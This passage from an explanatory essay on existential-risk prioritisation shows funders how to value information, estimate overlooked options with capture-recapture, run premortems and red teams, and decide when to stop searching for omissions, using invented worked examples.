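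The value of information is the expected value of choosing after learning something, minus the expected value of choosing now. If the three futures are equally likely and the committee will fund only one area, its best choice now is pandemic preparedness, which is worth 46.7 on average.

| What the committee learns before choosing | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.7 | 0 |
| Whether powerful AI comes soon | 70.0 | 23.3 |
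| Whether pathogens become easy to make | 63.3 | 16.7 |
| Whether major powers go to war | 63.3 | 16.7 |
| Which of the three futures will happen | 83.3 | 36.7 |

In the second row, the answer has a one-in-three chance of being yes, in which case the committee funds AI safety for a value of 100. Otherwise it funds pandemic preparedness, which averages 55 over the other two futures. The expected value is 100/3 + 2 × 55/3 = 70. The committee could spend up to a third of its budget on getting this answer and be no worse off.

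The committee cannot buy a perfect forecast. If a forecast about AI is right 80% of the time, the expected value is 60, and the forecast is worth up to 22% of the budget. A forecast that is right only 53% of the time is worth nothing, because the committee would fund pandemic preparedness regardless of the result. Forecasts about existential risk can be hard to check, so a funder may not know which of these two levels of accuracy she is paying for.

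Research can't resolve some uncertainties. The choice between AI safety and emergency food in the two-area portfolio depends on whether extinction deserves more than 43% of the weight. The committee would have to discuss that, which could cost much less than a forecast.

### Inputs that are not in the table

All these tests, like error bars, cover only what somebody has put into the model. Adding a missing candidate can change the answer even if that candidate looks unattractive.

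Suppose somebody adds a fifth area to the invented table, testing sewage for unknown pathogens. It does 100 units of good if pathogens become easy to make and none in the other futures. It has the largest regret of any area, so the committee would not choose it under minimax regret. But it raises the best possible result in the pathogen future from 80 to 100, which raises AI safety's largest regret from 60 to 80. Pandemic preparedness's largest regret stays at 70, so the committee should now choose pandemic preparedness over AI safety. The original test could not have shown that its result depended on an area missing from the table.

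Robust decision making comes closest to dealing with this, because its users add new plans and futures as they think of them. Mogensen and Thorstad also mention an argument that options which do well across all known futures may be more likely to avoid catastrophe in unknown ones, though they are not sure they would endorse it. The argument seems most plausible for general capabilities, such as emergency food, and least plausible for plans that analysts have tuned to a particular set of futures.

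Adding a missing criterion can also reverse a narrow lead. None of the three criteria in the table covers the risk of a permanent dictatorship, so testing the ranking with random sets of weights, however many, would not account for that risk.

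## Looking for what the analysis never included

Several methods can help analysts look for candidates and criteria missing from the table, though most of the evidence for these methods comes from fields such as software and engineering, where people eventually find out what they missed.

### Counting what two teams both missed

One simple method is to have separate teams list candidates without seeing each other's lists. Merging the lists fills some gaps, and the overlap between them gives a rough idea of how many candidates all the teams missed.

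Biologists count animals in the same way. They catch some, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch and see how many have marks. Suppose one team lists 40 ideas and another lists 30, with 12 ideas on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 30 ideas, or 40%, so its own 40 ideas are probably about 40% of the total:

estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams have seen 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different ideas, so about 42 of the estimated 100 are missing. This figure is rough because it depends on the number of shared ideas. With 9 shared ideas instead of 12, the estimated total would be 133, and with 15 it would be 80. A few decisions about whether ideas like "food stockpiles" and "emergency food" are the same could change the overlap that much.

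The formula assumes that every idea is equally easy to find. This is unlikely when both teams have read the same books and been to the same workshops. Suppose there are 100 ideas. Each team has a 60% chance of finding each of 50 familiar ones, and a 10% chance of finding each of 50 unfamiliar ones. On average, each team lists 35 ideas and the lists share 18.5, which gives an estimated total of 66. The teams would think they had missed about 15 ideas, when they had missed about 48. If the teams specialise in different subjects, the formula can instead overestimate the total, because their lists share few ideas even when together they include most of them.

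Software engineers have tested the method on documents with a known number of defects. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates its use in software inspection, where several people check a document for defects, to 1992. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) used data from professionals at a NASA centre who had inspected documents containing 15 to 29 known defects. They formed every possible group of two to six inspectors and compared each group's estimate with the true number.

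The estimates were generally too low. With two or three inspectors, every version of the formula was either typically wrong by more than 20% or occasionally far too high. With four or more, the best versions allowed some defects to be harder to find than others. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also report underestimates in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, and attribute them to assumptions that don't fully hold in software development.

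Briand and colleagues recommend a version called the jackknife. In its simplest form, it estimates the total number of ideas by taking the number found and adding (*k* − 1)/*k* times the number that only one team found, where *k* is the number of teams. If five teams list 70 different ideas between them, and 25 of these appear on only one list, the estimate is 70 + 25 × 4/5 = 90. A funder whose teams share the same training should treat this estimate as a minimum. The estimate also doesn't measure how good the missing ideas are.

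### Dividing the problem a second time

When causes were left out of the fault tree, participants in the experiments assigned far too little of those causes' share to "other". Analysts can look for a similar effect in their own work by scoring the same problem under a second set of categories. The check for categories that had disappeared in the 2017 diplomacy report was a limited version of this.

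For example, a group might first divide existential risk by hazard, then estimate how much of each hazard's share comes from slow change instead of a sudden disaster. (The figures are invented.)

| Hazard | Share of total risk | Part due to slow change | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Biological | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Nuclear war | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Other | 15% | 40% | 6% |
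| Total | 100% | | 10% |

Some weeks later, the analyst asks the group to divide the total between deliberate attacks, accidents and slow change, and the group gives slow change 25%. Either this figure or the earlier one could be wrong. The hazard list may have made people overlook slow processes, and being asked about three categories probably moved their later answer towards one third.

The analyst can now score a project on slow change using both figures. If it deserves funding at both 10% and 25%, or at neither, the choice of categories doesn't affect the decision. If it deserves funding only at 25%, the group should discuss what accounts for the 15-point difference. This comparison won't reveal a danger that the group left out both times, so it helps to have different people draw up the second set of categories.

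### Putting a number on "everything else"

A residual category such as "something unforeseen" is more likely to affect decisions if it has its own probability and budget. The probability is hard to elicit because people underestimate "other" when it comes at the end of a detailed list, but their estimates move towards 50% when they compare it with all the named dangers together. An analyst could ask both ways and treat the two answers as a range.

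Another check is to ask, as Aird does, how often people have discovered new risks and causes in the past, and whether that rate is changing. An analyst could take a list of dangers from 40 years ago and work out how much of today's estimated risk comes from dangers it left out. If that share is 30%, the old list needed a residual category of about 30%. Today's list might need a larger or smaller one, depending on how fast new technology creates new dangers.

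The residual category's share of the budget should usually be smaller than its share of the risk, because it is hard to work on a danger that nobody can name. Suppose the category accounts for 15% of total risk, but extra money reduces it only a third as effectively as it reduces the named risks. Under the logarithmic rule, its weight is 15/3, or 5, against 85 for the named risks, so it gets 5/90, or about 6%, of the budget. That money could pay for further searches and for general capabilities, such as laboratories that can expand quickly. One person should be responsible for the money, or it will probably go to the named risks.

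### Asking for more criteria

With a master list, the MBA students could name more than twice as many relevant objectives. In the follow-up study, category names and warnings also helped. Funders have no master list for existential-risk priorities, but they could compile one from the criteria that other organisations publish.

These prompts work best in the following order. Committee members should first write down their own criteria separately, so that they don't influence each other. The organiser can then warn them that they have probably missed about half, show them the category names, and finally show them the master list.

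People readily tick a criterion that sounds reasonable, so the committee should check whether the finalists differ on each new one. If they all score about the same, the committee can leave that criterion out. It should also check whether the new criterion is part of an old one, because counting both would give that concern extra weight.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes an exercise for a team to do before a project starts. In a premortem, the team assumes that the project has already failed and asks what went wrong, whereas in an ordinary critique they would ask what might go wrong. Each person writes down reasons for the failure alone, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. They then take turns reading one out, starting with the project manager, who later uses the list to improve the plan.

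The idea draws on a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. People who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Klein's article describes this as a 30% improvement in people's ability to identify reasons correctly, but Collins points out in *The premortem* that the study didn't assess whether the reasons were any good.

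The best evidence that premortems find real omissions comes from an experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), which Collins describes. In teams of four to six, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers had 45 minutes to assess a plan for fitting a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The scenario came from a real project whose staff had missed some serious risks. Teams that used a premortem were better at finding those risks than teams that brainstormed, and found more risks that expert judges rated as both creative and plausible. But the participants were assessing a detailed plan in their own line of work, which is easier than looking for gaps in a list of threats to humanity.

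Most other tests measured confidence. In a 2010 experiment by Veinott and colleagues, 178 students assessed a plan for a swine flu lockdown. A premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its drawbacks did. After suggesting solutions, the premortem group also regained more confidence than the other groups, which would be a problem if the solutions were weak. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found no significant difference between people who did the exercise alone and those who did it in groups, but with only 43 students they could easily have missed one.

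The evidence on whether premortems improve plans, which is their real aim, is mixed. Teams of Army cadets committed fewer fouls in timed field exercises when they used a premortem than when they used the standard military method. But *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 people, who predicted sports results or set themselves goals. The premortem reduced overconfidence but made people more likely to blame failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck. It did not make them more likely to do anything to improve their results.

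A foundation could make the same mistake by blaming an imagined failure on an unexpected election result. It would help to ask everyone to name at least one fault in the analysis itself. The choice of imagined failure also matters, because "humanity has gone extinct" will probably make people think of the hazards already on the list. "An area we rejected turned out to matter most" and "one of our grants made the danger worse" are better prompts.

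Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used premortems in government, warn that news of one may leak and weaken support for a strategy. Participants can also use the exercise to water down the plan, or to delay it in a futile attempt to remove every risk. Miller and Rosenblum therefore held theirs quietly, in a trusted group, without a written record. People may speak more freely in such a group, but they are also more likely to overlook the same things.

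### Checking the assumptions

Assumption-based planning, which James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed for the US Army, is a method for finding the beliefs an existing plan depends on. The table applies it, with hindsight, to Britain's pandemic plans from before Covid-19.

| Step | British example |
|---|---|
| Find an assumption that the plan depends on | An influenza scenario can represent every pandemic |
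| Ask how it could fail | Another virus might spread widely but slowly enough for contact tracing to help |
| Choose signposts, meaning early signs of failure | A new coronavirus passes between people, as SARS did |
| Take shaping actions, which make failure less likely | Help other countries contain such outbreaks |
| Take hedging actions, which prepare for failure | Build laboratories and tracing teams that can expand quickly |

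The first step is the hardest. Officials could have debated the influenza assumption if someone had written it down, but they had built it into the list of scenarios, where it was easy to overlook. Outsiders may find such assumptions more easily. Analysts can also ask, for each thing they left out, what would have to be true for the omission to be safe.

### Inviting critics and watching for new dangers

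A red team is a group whose job is to attack a plan. Its members have less reason than the planners to defend the original choices, but the planners usually pick the team, often from colleagues with similar training.

In the earlier example, two teams missed 48 of 100 ideas. A third team with the same strengths and weaknesses would find about nine of those 48, while a team familiar with the ideas the first two found unfamiliar, and unfamiliar with the rest, would find about 25. A funder who can afford only one more group should therefore choose people with a different background, even if they know less about existential risk. Some of their suggestions will be naive, but analysts can discard those quickly.

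Horizon scanning is a regular search for early signs of new threats and opportunities, whereas red teams look for faults in the present analysis. Aird lists its value and the best way to do it as open questions. Its value depends heavily on how many false alarms it raises. If a scan picks out 20 developments a year, one in 50 proves important, and each takes five hours to check, a funder will spend 250 hours checking for every important one it finds. A large foundation can spare that much time, but it is a lot for a small one.

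A scan also achieves nothing if nobody acts on it, as happened with the lessons of Britain's MERS exercise. Each development that passes the first check should go to a named person, with a date for deciding whether to add it to the list.

### Who else should take part

Involving more people is most likely to reveal missing criteria and affected groups, because people know a lot about what matters to them and how a plan would affect their lives. If one person in twelve would raise a certain concern, as happened at Seagate, a randomly chosen group of 12 has a 65% chance of including at least one person who would raise it, and a group of 30 has a 93% chance.

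These figures apply only if the group is drawn from a population where people have the concern. Adding more staff from British and American research institutes may do little to reveal what worries people in India or Nigeria. This strengthens Cremer and Kemp's case for involving more people, though it remains unclear how much participation would improve rankings of existential risks.

Members of the public can judge whether a plan for surviving an engineered pandemic leaves out disabled people, or whether they would accept emergency powers that could become permanent, even though they can't be expected to estimate the chance of such a pandemic. Future generations and animals can't take part, so somebody has to speak for them.

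### Maps of open questions

A map of open questions shows the unanswered questions that a shortlist usually leaves out. Aird's map divides broad questions into narrower ones, so a reader can see, for instance, that the value of preventing nuclear war depends partly on whether attackers would aim at cities or at weapons.

The map's main limitation is how Aird chose its questions. He assumed longtermism, mostly set moral questions aside, and left out any question on which practically all longtermists agree. This makes sense for a map meant to explain why longtermists disagree, but it means that a mistaken belief they all share won't appear on it. A funder could add a short page headed "things we all believe" and show it to people who don't share those beliefs.

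*Solving the Right Problem*, a current project by Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute, does something similar for AI. It is a systematic review of threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The researchers began with academic databases and the Alignment Forum, and are asking experts to send in anything the search missed, including book chapters and blog posts. They published their inclusion rules in advance, which makes it harder to drop an inconvenient document later.

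The experts first think of threat models they know, then check the list and submit only the missing documents. If they also reported how many were already on the list, the researchers could estimate how complete their search was. For example, if the experts thought of 50 documents and the list already had 40 of them, the search probably found about 80% of such documents. That figure would be too high if the experts and the researchers mostly knew the same famous papers. The review also can't include a threat that nobody has written about, so it is better at finding dangers that one group has overlooked than dangers that everyone has overlooked.

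### When to stop looking

Searching for omissions can make the final choice worse. If a team with 700 hours for its final reports goes from ten finalists to twenty, it has 35 hours for each instead of 70. A longer list also makes it more likely that the top option ranked first by luck. Objections can also continue indefinitely, because a critic can always name another danger or group that the analysts left out.

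A funder needs a rule for when to stop, and it should adopt one before it knows which areas are ranking highest. This rule would suit a medium-sized foundation.

1. Set aside a fixed share of the analysts' time for the search, say 10%.
2. Get separate lists from at least four groups, including one from outside the field.
3. Pursue an objection only if it names something missing and a rough calculation shows that it could change which areas get funded.
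4. Stop when two rounds in a row, with different critics, have left the chosen areas unchanged, or when the time runs out.
5. Set a date for the next review, and list the signposts that would bring it forward.

The third step answers many objections quickly. The reversal rule shows how much weight a proposed criterion would need to reverse the result, and few committees would give a new criterion as much as a third of the total. Analysts should do this calculation for critics who can't do it themselves, or they will hear only from people who already think as they do.

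The list may still be incomplete when the search stops. If 20 objections in a row have changed nothing, up to 14% of similar objections could still matter (at 95% confidence), and that limit doesn't apply to objections of a different kind. But another round has to be worth its cost. For a foundation with $10 million to spend, a round with a 5% chance of leading to a choice that does 10% more good is worth about $50,000.

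### What to publish

Readers can look for omissions too, if the published report gives them enough to work with. It should include:

- the question, its boundaries, and who paid for the work and took part in it
- the full first list, with a reason for each rejection
- any hazards, criteria or affected groups that the analysts left out on purpose
- the ranking under at least one other set of categories
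- the probability and budget of the residual category
- the main objections, including those the analysts rejected, and what would have changed their minds
- the date of the next review and the signposts that would bring it forward

Much of this takes little work. The 2017 team could have published its 90 early rejections in a spreadsheet, with a reason of a word or two beside each, such as "duplicate" or "too general".

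Some items shouldn't be public. A detailed account of a new way to start a pandemic could help someone do it, and Aird's map includes the question of when to worry about such information. Analysts can say how many items they withheld and let a trusted outsider check them. A premortem can also stay private, as Miller and Rosenblum prefer, as long as the report describes any changes it prompted.
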